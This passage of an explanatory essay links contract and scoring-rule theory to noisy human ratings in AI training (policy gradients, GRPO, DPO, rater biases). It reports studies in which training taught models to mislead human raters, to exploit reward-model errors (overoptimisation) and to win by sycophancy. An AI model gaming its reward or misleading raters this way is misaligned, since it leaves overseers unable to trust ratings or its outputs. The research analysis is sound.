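Suppose the regulator treated the firm as a forecaster and paid it a fee minus (y − m)²/4. The firm with θ = 0.6 would forecast savings of 0.6 and deliver that on average, but it would exert no effort, so the regulator would get no extra savings. The bonus of y²/4 doesn't affect a forecaster's report, but it provides the firm's entire incentive to work.

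When T is concave, the regulator needs a squared term with the opposite sign. The term −y²/2 in the repaired contract affects the firm's effort, so the regulator has to keep it. As a result, the average payment depends on σ².

In that contract, as with a forecaster, a mistake about the variance changes only the level of pay. The level matters to the regulator because it may overpay firms or lose them. Fitting a model by least squares involves no contract that could be refused, so the level of the score doesn't matter in this way.

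### Absolute error and the median

Clients also score forecasts by absolute error, the distance between y and m. Raising m slightly reduces this distance when y is above m and increases it by the same amount when y is below. The analyst therefore does best to report the median, the figure with at least half the probability on or above it and at least half on or below it.

In the example, the median is 0.9. The average absolute error is 0.30 for a report of 0.9 and 0.36 for a report of 1.2. If the firm's true saving is 1.2, the errors in its accounts average zero but are asymmetric, so the best forecast under absolute error is 0.3 below the mean. With symmetric errors, the median and mean are equal.

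The median also ignores the size of rare, large outcomes. If the highest figure were 5.1 instead of 2.1, the mean would rise to 1.8 and the median would stay at 0.9. Ignoring the size of large figures is useful if they are typing errors, but misleading if they are real savings. Huber loss is a compromise that squares small errors but grows only linearly for errors above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the best report in the original example is 1.1. *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss* (2021) describes the family of scores that includes Huber loss and has the scores for the median and the mean as limiting cases.

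Gneiting simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset's value to show how much the choice of scoring rule can matter. A statistician knew the true mean each day and reported it, a pessimist always predicted 0.05, and an optimist always predicted 5. Under squared error, the statistician did best, with an average loss of 5.07 against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. Under absolute error, the pessimist narrowly beat the statistician, with an average loss of 0.96 against 0.97, because the asset's value was so skewed that its median was less than half its mean. A statistician who knew the scoring rule would have reported the median and had an average loss of only 0.86.

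### Paying salespeople for forecasts

A salesperson both forecasts sales and influences them. If an employer paid only for accuracy, the salesperson could forecast low sales and stop selling once they reached the forecast. In 1978, Gonik described a scheme to prevent this, which he had introduced at IBM's Brazilian operations. *Salesforce Incentives, Market Information, and Production/Inventory Planning* (Chen, 2005) analysed the scheme and compared it with a menu of linear contracts.

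The salesperson submits a forecast F. If actual sales equal F, the pay is αF + β. Each unit below the forecast costs the salesperson u, and each unit above it earns v, where u > α > v > 0. With α = 0.5, u = 0.8, v = 0.4 and β = 0, a salesperson who sells 100 units earns 50 with a forecast of 100, 48 with a forecast of 80, and 44 with a forecast of 120. Pay is highest when the forecast is accurate, and each additional unit sold raises pay whatever the forecast.

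This is the same as an ordinary commission of 0.5 per unit with a penalty for forecasting errors. The penalty is 0.3 for each unit that sales fall short of the forecast and 0.1 for each unit they exceed it. This penalty is absolute error with unequal weights, so it does not generally elicit the mean. With these numbers, a risk-neutral salesperson forecasts a figure that sales have a one-in-four chance of falling below.

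In Chen's model, sales are the sum of effort, a market condition (good or bad) that only the salesperson knows, and a normally distributed error. The salesperson is risk-averse. The employer must decide how much to produce before it sees the sales, so it benefits from a good forecast. The salesperson's forecast differs from expected sales by the same amount in both markets, so the employer can subtract this amount and infer the market condition.

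Chen calculated the best version of each contract in 81 numerical examples, which varied the market conditions, the size of the errors, the salesperson's risk aversion and the cost of production. On average, Gonik's scheme earned the employer 4.27 per cent less than the menu of linear contracts. A single linear contract, from which the employer learns nothing about the market, earned 3.97 per cent less than Gonik's scheme. The menu earned 8.82 per cent less than the employer could have earned by observing both the market and the effort.

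Chen suggests that the menu does better because it can induce more effort in a good market. Under Gonik's scheme, effort depends only on α and is the same in both markets. The menu's advantage was larger when the two markets differed more, and smaller when sales were noisier or the salesperson was more risk-averse.

Replacing the line αF + β with a quadratic function of F, and setting both u and v equal to its slope, turns Gonik's scheme into a menu of tangents. Effort then varies with the market, but in preliminary calculations Chen found that this closed little of the gap. With only two market conditions, an employer needs just two lines and can choose them freely, whereas the tangents form a continuum of options all tied to the same curve. Chen expects this disadvantage to shrink as the number of possible market conditions grows.

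These comparisons assume that the salesperson already knows the market. In *Provision of Incentives for Information Acquisition*, Chen, Lai and Xiao (2016) studied a salesperson who must work to learn about it, and the ranking can reverse. In a linear menu, the same commission rates have to motivate both research and selling, and these aims can conflict. A contract with a commission and a separate penalty for forecasting errors can motivate each independently. If the salesperson can still leave after doing the research, the menu's ability to separate good markets from bad ones becomes more valuable. The forecast-based contract then does better only if a mismatch between production and demand is costly enough.

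### Forecasters who dislike risk

A risk-averse forecaster may not report the mean even under squared-error scoring. Suppose an analyst forecasts an event, with y = 1 if it happens and y = 0 if it does not, so the mean of y is the event's probability. The payment for a report of m is 1 − (y − m)². An analyst who thinks the event has an 80 per cent chance and reports 0.8 would earn 0.96 if it happens and 0.36 if it does not. With constant absolute risk aversion of r = 2, the analyst instead reports about 0.67 and earns 0.89 or 0.55. The analyst moves the report towards one half because this narrows the gap between the two payments. If all payments were a tenth as large, the same analyst would report about 0.78.

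Leaving out the y² term now changes the best report too. Suppose the same analyst believes y is normal with a mean of 1.2 and a variance of 0.1. Under squared error, the best report is still 1.2, because the risk is symmetric. Under 2my − m², it is only about 0.86, because a larger m makes the payment more sensitive to y.

An experimenter can try to remove these distortions by paying in lottery tickets, so that a better score raises the chance of winning a fixed prize. With only two possible outcomes, expected utility rises in proportion to the chance of winning, so the analyst should maximise the average score whatever their attitude to risk. Many laboratory tests of this method used auctions, where bidding strategies can obscure its effect. Experiments with simpler choices between lotteries give it some support.

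## Which steps of training on human ratings are linear in the rating?

A developer who trains a model on human ratings does not need to get the average reward right, because the model cannot refuse the contract. The model also does not choose from a menu of contracts, so only the part of the contract theory that concerns averages carries over. Rating errors that average zero cancel out in any training step that is linear in the ratings, but usually not in a nonlinear step. Training pipelines often contain both kinds of step.

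### The policy gradient

Suppose a model answers a prompt with output o with probability π(o), and let x(o) be the output's true quality. The developer wants to change the model's parameters so that its average quality rises. This average is the sum of π(o)x(o) over all possible outputs. A small change in the parameters affects the probabilities but not the quality of any output. If ∇ stands for the rate of change with respect to the parameters, average quality therefore changes at the rate Σ x(o)∇π(o). Since ∇π(o) equals π(o)∇log π(o), this sum is the

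average of x(o)∇log π(o)

over the outputs that the model produces. The developer can estimate this average, known as the policy gradient, by sampling some outputs and multiplying each one's quality by ∇log π(o). Training then moves the parameters in that direction.

The developer has only a rating, y = x(o) + ε. Using y in place of x(o) adds the average of ε∇log π(o) to the gradient. This term is zero if ε averages zero for every output, because ∇log π(o) depends on the output and not on the error.

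Noise does make the estimate less precise. Suppose a model has only two outputs, A (worth 1) and B (worth 0), and produces each half the time. Let its single parameter be the log-odds of A, so that ∇log π is 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. With exact ratings, an A contributes 0.5 and a B contributes nothing, so the average is 0.25. If each rating is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low, an A contributes 1 or 0 and a B contributes −0.5 or 0.5. The average is still 0.25, but the variance is five times as large, so the developer needs five times as many rated outputs for the same precision.

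Adding a constant to every rating also makes no difference on average, because the probabilities always sum to 1 and ∇log π(o) therefore averages zero. The developer can therefore ignore a constant bias, which cost the regulator money. A developer who rewards the square of the rating also does not need to know the variance σ² if it is the same for every output, because the squared rating averages x² + σ² and σ² is then just an added constant. But if ratings are noisier for some outputs than for others, rewarding the square pushes the model towards the noisier ones.

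### Reward models

A developer who cannot afford a human rating for every output can use a reward model to score most of them. If the model is fitted to numerical ratings by squared error, it estimates the mean rating, so with enough ratings, errors that average zero cancel here too. With fewer ratings, some of these errors remain in the reward model, which then gives the same output the same wrong score every time, so sampling more outputs cannot average them away.

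Developers often ask raters which of two outputs is better instead of asking for a number. They then usually fit a Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that a rater prefers A to B with probability

1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

where r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two outputs. This formula holds if the rater adds an independent random error to each reward and picks the higher total, provided the errors follow a particular distribution called the Gumbel distribution. The model infers the size of a reward gap from how often raters disagree. If they always agreed, the data would show only which output was better, and the fitted gap would grow without limit.

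Other kinds of noise distort the fitted rewards. Suppose A is better than B by 2, and B is better than C by 2. Under the Bradley–Terry model, raters prefer A to B 88 per cent of the time, B to C equally often, and A to C 98 per cent of the time. Now suppose raters also press the wrong button in a tenth of comparisons. The figures fall to 80 per cent for A over B and B over C, and 89 per cent for A over C. Under the model, these correspond to reward gaps of 1.42 and 2.05. The second gap should be twice the first, so no set of rewards fits all three comparisons exactly. The order is still right, but the gap between A and C has shrunk by almost half and the other two by 29 per cent.

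### Picking the highest score

A developer can also have the model write several outputs and keep the one with the highest score. Taking the maximum is not a linear step, so errors in the scores do not cancel. Suppose the model writes 16 outputs, and their true quality and the errors in their scores are independent and follow a standard normal distribution. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2. The highest of 16 normal draws is on average about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest score averages about 2.5. Half the variance of the scores comes from errors, so the chosen output's true quality averages only about 1.25. If the developer could choose by true quality, the average would be about 1.77.

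The developer can find the true gain by having someone rate the winner again. If the new error is independent of the old one, the new rating averages 1.25. Averaging two independent ratings of each output before choosing would raise the true gain to about 1.44.

Training against a reward model can have a similar effect, because it favours outputs that the reward model overrates as well as outputs that are good. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained the language model Qwen3 8B to write short Python programs. In one run, a smaller model judged whether each program would pass its tests. The judge's scores kept rising, while the score on the real tests peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652. With a larger judge, the real-test score peaked at 0.871, close to the 0.900 reached by training on the real tests. Each judge had only one run, and the comparison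 does not show which of the judges' errors caused the gap.

### Dividing by the spread

In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm, the model gives a group of answers to each prompt. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean rating from each rating and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Subtracting the mean is linear in the ratings, but dividing by the standard deviation is not. Suppose that, within a large group, true quality and independent noise each have a standard deviation of 1. The ratings then have a standard deviation of √2, so the division shrinks the signal to 1/√2, or about 71 per cent, of its size without noise.

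If the outputs for another prompt differ less in quality, with a standard deviation of 0.25, the same noise shrinks their signal to 24 per cent. Noise therefore reduces the relative weight of prompts whose outputs are close in quality, whereas an equal reduction for every prompt would be much like training with smaller steps.

In small groups, GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation can even reverse the direction of training. With two outputs, the higher-rated one always gets +1 and the lower-rated one −1, however large the gap. Suppose A is worth 1 and B is worth 0. Raters always give B a 0, but they give A −0.5 four times out of five and 7 otherwise. A's rating averages 1, so the errors are unbiased. Yet A gets −1 four times out of five, for an average of −0.6, so training moves the model towards B on average. The plain policy gradient would move it towards A, as would Dr. GRPO,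 a variant that leaves out the division.

GRPO also limits how far the model can move on one batch of ratings, which is called clipping. In Plesner and colleagues' set-up, a positive reward for a word has no further effect once that word's probability has risen by 28 per cent, but a negative reward still does. Suppose a word has passed this limit and its true reward, after subtracting the mean, is 0.5. Without noise, this reward has no effect. If errors turn it into 1.5 or −0.5 with equal probability, only the −0.5 has an effect, so the noise lowers the word's probability on average. Plesner and colleagues show that, because of clipping, simple calculations of the average gradient don't fully describe real training runs.

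### Yes/no ratings with random flips

Suppose a rater marks each output as acceptable or not. Let r be 1 for a good output and 0 for a bad one, and suppose a random slip reverses each rating with probability p. The average rating is then

p + (1 − 2p)r.

These errors do not average to zero for each output, since raters can only underrate a good output and overrate a bad one. But the average rating is still linear in r. If p is below one half, good outputs still get higher ratings on average than bad ones, and the policy gradient points in the right direction but is smaller. When p = 0.2, it is 60 per cent of its usual size.

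Usually the two mistakes are not equally common. If raters accept a bad output with probability a and reject a good one with probability b, the average rating is a + (1 − a − b)r. Two papers, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, and El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, correct for this by replacing the rating y with

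(y − a)/(1 − a − b),

which averages r. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, an acceptance counts as 1.29 and a rejection as −0.14. A good output then averages 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14, which is 1, and a bad one averages zero.

This correction, like the regulator's correction for the variance, requires information about the errors. El Mansouri and colleagues estimated a and b by running a reward model on about 1,500 solutions whose correctness they knew. Cai and colleagues estimated b during training by sending a random sample of rejected answers to a second checker.

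The benefit of the correction is less clear, because it only shifts and rescales the rewards. Both papers point out that subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its spread would remove the correction completely. Without the division, the correction multiplies the gradient by 1/(1 − a − b), and the developer could get much the same effect by taking larger steps.

The scale matters more if the developer also penalises the model for moving away from its starting point, as is common. Noise weakens the reward but not the penalty, so training stops too early. El Mansouri and colleagues proved that, when this penalty is fixed, noise strictly lowers final accuracy in their model of GRPO. Their correction for GRPO therefore also replaces the spread of the ratings with an estimate of the spread of the true rewards.

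### Experiments with noisy checkers

Researchers often study noise on maths and programming tasks, because an automatic checker can supply nearly exact ratings and they can then add errors. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) predicts that noise changes the speed of learning but not the final result, as long as the checker is more likely to accept a correct answer than a wrong one. In training runs of limited length, however, noise usually lowers the final score.

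El Mansouri and colleagues trained two small models with Dr. GRPO on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and randomly reversed some of the checker's verdicts. Without noise, Qwen3-0.6B solved 74.3 per cent of the problems and Llama-3.2-1B solved 65.7 per cent. The table gives the percentages with noise.

| Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Qwen, uncorrected | Qwen, corrected | Llama, uncorrected | Llama, corrected |
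|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% | 71.1 | 71.8 | 60.1 | 70.6 |
| 10% | 20% | 69.4 | 71.2 | 59.8 | 71.0 |
| 20% | 30% | 65.9 | 70.6 | 53.0 | 68.5 |
| 30% | 40% | 62.2 | 68.3 | 50.2 | 54.7 |
| 40% | 50% | 48.4 | 56.3 | 35.0 | 38.5 |

The correction helped in every case. Under light noise, the corrected Llama model even did better than the one trained without noise. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also helps the model generalise. Or the larger rewards may have outweighed the penalty for moving away from the starting point, which might have helped without noise too.

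The damage also varied widely between models. On MATH, a harder set of problems, the noise level in the table's fourth row cut Qwen3-4B's score from 52.2 to 24.9 per cent, but Llama-3.2-3B's only from 52.8 to 52.6 per cent.

Cai and colleagues tested a checker whose errors depended on an answer's format. It rejected 5 per cent of correct answers in a standard format and 45 per cent of those in an unusual one, and it accepted 20 per cent of wrong answers. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 20.3 per cent on six maths benchmarks before training, 17.6 per cent after training without the correction and 31.2 per cent after training with it.

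They also tried a simpler method that requires only b. It gives an accepted answer a reward of b and a rejected one b − 1. The model trained this way scored 31.9. But this reward is the rating minus a constant, and subtracting a constant doesn't change the average policy gradient. The corrected runs also left out the division by the group's spread, so some of the improvement may come from that change and not from knowing the error rates.

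Plesner and colleagues' experiments also suggest that the division matters. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 programming problems, in groups of 16 programs per problem, and compared several ways of reversing test results. At flip rate p, all of them gave programs that were run on the tests the same average reward, p + (1 − 2p)r. When a flip reversed every result in a group at once, the average score stayed within about 1 percentage point of the noise-free 0.890 for flip rates up to 20 per cent, although the uncertainty at 20 per cent allows a loss of almost 3 points. At 30 per cent it stayed within about 2 points. At 40 per cent the best score fell from 0.900 to 0.817.

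At a flip rate of 10 per cent, reversing whole groups gave a best score of 0.891, reversing the results of individual programs gave 0.864, and reversing individual tests gave 0.854. Reversing a whole group changes the sign of every standardised reward but not its size, so each reward's average over the random flips is exactly 1 − 2p times its noise-free value, where p is the flip rate. Separate flips also change the order and spread of the rewards within a group. The runs with separate flips used only two random seeds, so the size of the difference in scores is uncertain.

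Errors shared by a whole group can cancel. *X-Coder* (2026) trained a model on programming problems with machine-made tests, about 5 per cent of which had the wrong expected result. All eight programs written for a problem faced the same tests, so a faulty test that lowers all eight scores by the same amount has no effect once the algorithm subtracts their mean.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies and concluded that random errors mostly slow learning, although they also lower final accuracy when training is short or includes a penalty for moving away from the starting point. In one of these studies, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0 per cent on a maths benchmark when 40 per cent of questions had reversed rewards, compared with 75.9 per cent without noise, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30 per cent were reversed. The two kinds of mistake can also differ in how much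 harm they do. In the experiments of *Rate or Fate?*, a checker with 1 − a − b = 0.3 led to a score of 16.0 when it mostly rejected correct answers and 14.6 when it mostly accepted wrong ones, compared with 20.8 without noise.

### Wrong answer keys and random rewards

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, dispute the claim that such training tolerates noise well. Earlier researchers had reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B learned almost as well from an answer key in which every answer was wrong as from a correct one. Zhu and Kang checked that key and found that about 16 per cent of its "wrong" answers were correct. After they removed these, a model trained on the key scored 9 percentage points lower than one trained on correct answers, and no better than one rewarded only for formatting its answer properly. When half the key was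 wrong, several improved algorithms, including Cai and colleagues' simpler correction, produced scores about the same as ordinary GRPO's and more than 3 points below those from training on correct answers.

These results are compatible with the theory, because a wrong key rejects the correct answer and accepts the same wrong one every time, instead of reversing ratings at random. The average rating is then no longer an increasing linear function of r, and more samples do not help. In a second experiment, Zhu and Kang corrected 600 examples from a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and found errors in 62 per cent of them. Models trained on the original examples were 5 to 12 per cent less accurate than those trained on the corrected ones.

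A high score after training on noisy rewards also does not prove that the model learned from them. Qwen2.5-Math models improved on standard benchmarks even when their rewards were random or wrong, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) attributes the gains to answers the models had already memorised. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) measured the effect of random rewards at many stages of several models' development. Performance fell in all eight comparisons at one stage and rose in six of eight at another, but none of these changes was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Under the plain policy gradient, coin-toss rewards have no effect on average, so any consistent change must come from a nonlinear step such as clipping, or from some part of the reward that is not random.

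### Experiments with flipped preferences

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) explains that DPO's loss function comes from the Bradley–Terry model and so makes the same assumption about noise. One remedy, cDPO, lowers the target probability for the preferred output from 1 to 1 − p, where p is the share of flipped labels.

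Another remedy, rDPO, removes the effect of the flips on average. Let L be the loss if the recorded label is right and L′ the loss if it is reversed. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), rDPO replaces L with

[(1 − p)L − pL′]/(1 − 2p).

At a flip rate of p = 0.2, the corrected loss is 1.33L − 0.33L′, where L is the loss for the recorded label and L′ is the loss for the opposite label. When the recorded label is wrong, L and L′ are swapped. Averaging over right and wrong labels therefore cancels the loss for the false label and leaves exactly the loss for the true one. The method works even though the loss is a curved function of the rewards, because a label can be wrong in only one way. But it requires knowing the flip rate, and it fails at p = 0.5, where the labels contain no information.

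In experiments, these corrections reduce the damage but do not eliminate it. *CompassDPO* (2026) flipped up to 30 per cent of the labels in a dataset of safety comparisons. DPO was highly sensitive to the flips. The corrections slowed the decline, but performance still dropped noticeably at higher flip rates. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) made the probability of a flip depend on the pair of outputs, so no single p was right for every pair. DPO again deteriorated quickly, while cDPO and rDPO held up moderately well. A method that estimated a separate flip probability for each pair did best.

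*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) instead gives less weight to labels that look unreliable. The experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B, 19,852 comparisons and three random seeds per flip rate. At flip rates of 10, 20 and 30 per cent, judges preferred the resulting model to one trained by ordinary DPO on unflipped labels in 53.4, 53.7 and 55.1 per cent of cases. On average, a flipped comparison lost 2.4 to 3.2 times as much weight as a correct one, so the method identified some of the flips. But removing flips could at best recover the original labels, so the method's lead over DPO on those labels must have another source, perhaps the reweighting of unflipped comparisons.

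## Are the errors in human ratings unbiased and independent of the behaviour rated?

In most of the training experiments above, researchers added the errors themselves, usually by reversing labels at random. By contrast, people who rate AI outputs favour some kinds of answer over others and are less consistent when answers are close in quality. A model under training can learn to produce the answers they overrate.

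### Biases that change which answer wins

A constant bias in the ratings does not affect the average policy gradient. The bias can even differ between prompts or raters, as long as all the answers to one prompt share it, as they do when one harsh rater scores them all. But if a harsh rater scores one answer and a lenient rater scores another, the difference between their scores partly reflects who rated which answer.

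Differences in severity between trained human raters can be small. In an audit of essay scoring, *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports that two trained humans differed in severity by about 1 per cent of the score range. The severities of language models scoring the same kind of essay spanned 15 to 33 per cent of the range.

A bias that varies with the answer is more harmful than a constant one. Suppose answer A is worth 70 points and answer B, which is longer, is worth 67. If raters give the longer answer 5 extra points, B scores 72 to A's 70, and training pushes the model towards longer and worse answers.

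Raters reward length. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 in which people rated up to four answers to the same prompt on a scale from 1 to 100. The analysis covered 1,396 people and 29,347 answers from 21 models. An answer one standard deviation longer than its rivals scored 5.56 points higher, after controlling for the model that wrote it, its position on the screen and its other measured features. Per standard deviation, lists and headings raised the score by 1.93 points, and the language of refusals and disclaimers lowered it by 2.14.

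Not all of this is error, because a longer answer may contain more useful information. The effect of length was also smaller, at 1.84 points, when people rated two answers from the same model. In the example above, if length has no value of its own, a bonus of 5.56 points lets B overtake A, but a bonus of 1.84 does not. Chen and colleagues also cite 2024 work by Hosking and others, in which people judged assertive answers to be more factual than they were.

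Raters may also favour answers that agree with the user. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked for this bias in three collections of human comparisons. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request. Chatbot Arena records the votes of real users, and Community Alignment was designed to study the values of people in five countries. A language model graded how far each answer agreed with the user's claims and whether those claims were valid, in 41,783 examples. (In a separate check, the grader matched the majority of three human judges on 92 per cent of 299 items.)

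The table shows how much more often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

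Some of this preference for agreement is justified, since an answer should agree with a user who is right. The clearest sign of bias is the 23.4-point preference in Chatbot Arena for agreeing with invalid moral claims. Community Alignment's raters leaned slightly the other way on such claims. The bias therefore seems to depend on who the raters are and what they judge, although the prompts and models also differed between the two collections.

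Training can change the bias as well. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether a model's answers to reading questions, or its computer programs, were correct. Training on human feedback made the model better at convincing these people but no better at the tasks. Their rate of accepting wrong outputs rose by 24.1 per cent for the reading questions and 18.3 per cent for the programs. A developer who corrected the rewards using raters' error rates from before training would therefore be using outdated figures.

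### Ratings near the top of the scale

Rating errors that would otherwise average zero become biased near the ends of the scale. Suppose the maximum rating is 5 and an answer has a true score of 4.8, with an error equally likely to be 0.5 up or 0.5 down. Without the maximum, the rating would be 5.3 or 4.3. With it, the rating is 5 or 4.3, so the average is 4.65 instead of 4.8.

With the same errors, an answer with a true score of 4.5 receives an average rating of 4.5, and a perfect answer averages 4.75. For a true score x between 4.5 and 5, the average rating is 2.25 + x/2, so it rises by only half of any improvement. A linear reward therefore gives only half the intended incentive to improve within this range.

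The ceiling can also reverse the order of two answers if raters are less sure about one of them. An answer worth 4.9 with errors of 1 in either direction receives 5 or 3.9, an average of 4.45. An answer worth 4.6 with errors of 0.2 averages 4.6, so it ranks higher. Like the regulator's downward-bending schedules, the ceiling bends the reward downward and so penalises variance. In training, this penalty favours bland answers over better ones that divide raters.

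In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two answers were, with 5 as the maximum. The researchers included some identical pairs, which received a 5 in 46 of 48 ratings and a 4 in the other two, for an average of 4.96. Errors on these pairs could only lower the average, because no rating above 5 was possible. The loss was tiny because identical texts are easy to recognise. In PRISM, people also rated their preferred answers on qualities such as fluency and safety. Those two averaged 84 and 85 out of 100, and Chen and colleagues describe the ratings of these answers as clustered near the ceiling.

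Comparisons avoid this problem. A rater who would give two answers a 5 each can still say which is better.

### How consistent raters are

The size of the errors varies with the task and with how close the answers are. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices, and they preferred the same answer in 68.0 per cent of cases. If each choice independently matches a person's settled preference with probability q, two choices agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is 0.68 when q is 0.8. The result is therefore consistent with people choosing against their settled preference in one comparison out of five, but real changes of mind could produce the same result, and the sample is small.

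Choices that people had first described as "slightly better" were less consistent, so the researchers tested their reward models only on the "much better" ones. The Bradley–Terry model allows for this difference in consistency, but a single flip rate for all pairs does not.

Agreement between raters ranges from very low to almost perfect. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five annotators labelled each turn of a conversation, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the items. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports an average pairwise correlation of 0.967 among nine people who rated 300 model responses.

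Agreement may also depend on which quality the raters are judging. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated emotional support from language models. The study measured agreement by kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.80 for how much a reply soothed the user and 0.69 for how much it helped the user see the problem differently. The confidence intervals, 0.58 to 0.90 and 0.39 to 0.85, are too wide to be sure that agreement differed between the two qualities.

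A developer therefore cannot assume that the variance measured on one task holds on another. This matters most for methods that divide by the spread of the ratings, such as GRPO.

Some differences between raters are stable. Chen and colleagues estimated how strongly each person in PRISM rewarded length, measured in standard deviations of that person's ratings. The weights averaged 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If the weights are normally distributed, about 9 per cent of raters prefer shorter answers, other things being equal. But the estimates for individual raters were poor, because most people had only about six conversations.

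### Errors that raters share

Averaging over many raters removes their individual quirks but leaves whatever they have in common. In PRISM, averaging would leave the average weight of 0.23 on length.

The same applies to random errors that raters share, such as a misleading sentence that fools most readers. Suppose each rating contains a private error with a variance of 0.8 and a shared error with a variance of 0.2, for a total error variance of 1. Averaging five ratings reduces the variance to 0.36, and averaging 100 reduces it to 0.208, but no number of raters brings it below 0.2. The regulator with two auditors had the same problem when both relied on the same misdated invoice.

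Working conditions are one possible source of shared errors. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, suggests that tired or unmotivated raters may fall back on the rule that longer is better. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that if raters work under the same conditions, their biases may be correlated, and checks based on agreement will not remove them. Such checks may even increase the error, because a developer who discards ratings that differ from the majority's may discard those of the few people who noticed a mistake. High agreement, even a correlation of 0.967, shows that raters respond to the same things, but it doesn't show that they are responding to quality.

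### Disagreement without error

We have so far assumed that each output has one true score, x, from which ratings deviate, but many outputs may have no such score. One person wants a short answer and another a detailed one, and neither is mistaken. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) separates three sources of variation in human ratings: different interpretations of the task, lapses of attention, and having to pick one option when several seem reasonable. Only the lapses resemble the accounting errors in the regulator's problem.

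*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) covers 14 studies in which people and language models classified texts. The models disagreed with a human coder mostly on texts that the human coders also disagreed about. The paper's interpretation is that the texts or the instructions were ambiguous. But people and models could also make more mistakes on difficult texts, so this pattern alone cannot show whether ambiguity or error caused the disagreements.

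Repeated ratings by the same person help distinguish carelessness from differences in taste, because careless raters contradict their own earlier ratings, while people with different tastes rate consistently even though they disagree with each other. In PRISM, people who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave less weight to length in later ones, which is evidence of real differences in taste.

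If people have different preferences, the format of the ratings can decide which output wins. Suppose 60 per cent of raters value answer A one point above B, 40 per cent value B three points above A, and all of them report their preferences without error. B's average rating is 0.6 points higher, but A wins 60 per cent of comparisons, so a Bradley–Terry model gives A the higher reward, by 0.41. More ratings would make both results more precise but would not make them agree. The developer has to decide whether performance means the average benefit, the majority's choice or something else before asking whether the ratings measure it without bias.

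### How training finds favourable errors

The firm in the regulator's problem could not choose the error in its accounts. But when a model trains against a fixed reward model, the score for each output has a fixed error, so training that selects an output also selects the error in its score.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers.

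| Answer | Initial probability | True acceptability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The reward ranks the two common answers correctly, but it is highest for the rare third answer, which has the lowest acceptability. If training moves all the probability to that answer, average acceptability falls from 0.74 to 0.40.

Adding 0.19 to every reward removes the overall bias, so the errors average zero over the answers the model gives at the start, but the third answer still scores highest. The linear contract requires the errors to average zero for each behaviour separately, not just overall.

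Models that judge answers can also exaggerate human raters' biases. According to *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), language models acting as judges preferred sycophantic answers about 75 to 85 per cent of the time, whereas people preferred them about half the time.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as optimisation against a reward model continues. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a large reward model instead and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on comparisons labelled by the large one, then optimised against the smaller models. The labels contained no random errors, so the smaller models' mistakes came from what they had failed to learn.

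The true score first rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the model's outputs have moved from their starting point. When the developer picks the best of several outputs, the change in the true score is approximately

d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the reward model. The gain is largest at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance it is gone. Reinforcement learning followed a similar formula, with log d in place of the second d. Reward models trained on more comparisons gave higher true scores and less over-optimisation.

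Normally distributed errors that are independent of quality cannot explain the fall. Gao and colleagues show that with such errors, the true gain is a fixed share of the apparent gain, equal to the variance of quality divided by the sum of the variances of quality and error. The true score would therefore grow more slowly than the reward but would never fall. In the earlier example of picking the best of 16 outputs, the share was one half.

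### Why the tail of the errors matters

Strong optimisation selects outputs with extreme scores, so it improves quality only if an extreme score is still evidence of quality. Suppose an output is equally likely to be good (worth 1) or bad (worth 0). The table shows the odds that it is good, given its score, for four kinds of error.

| Errors | Score of 2 | Score of 4 | Score of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
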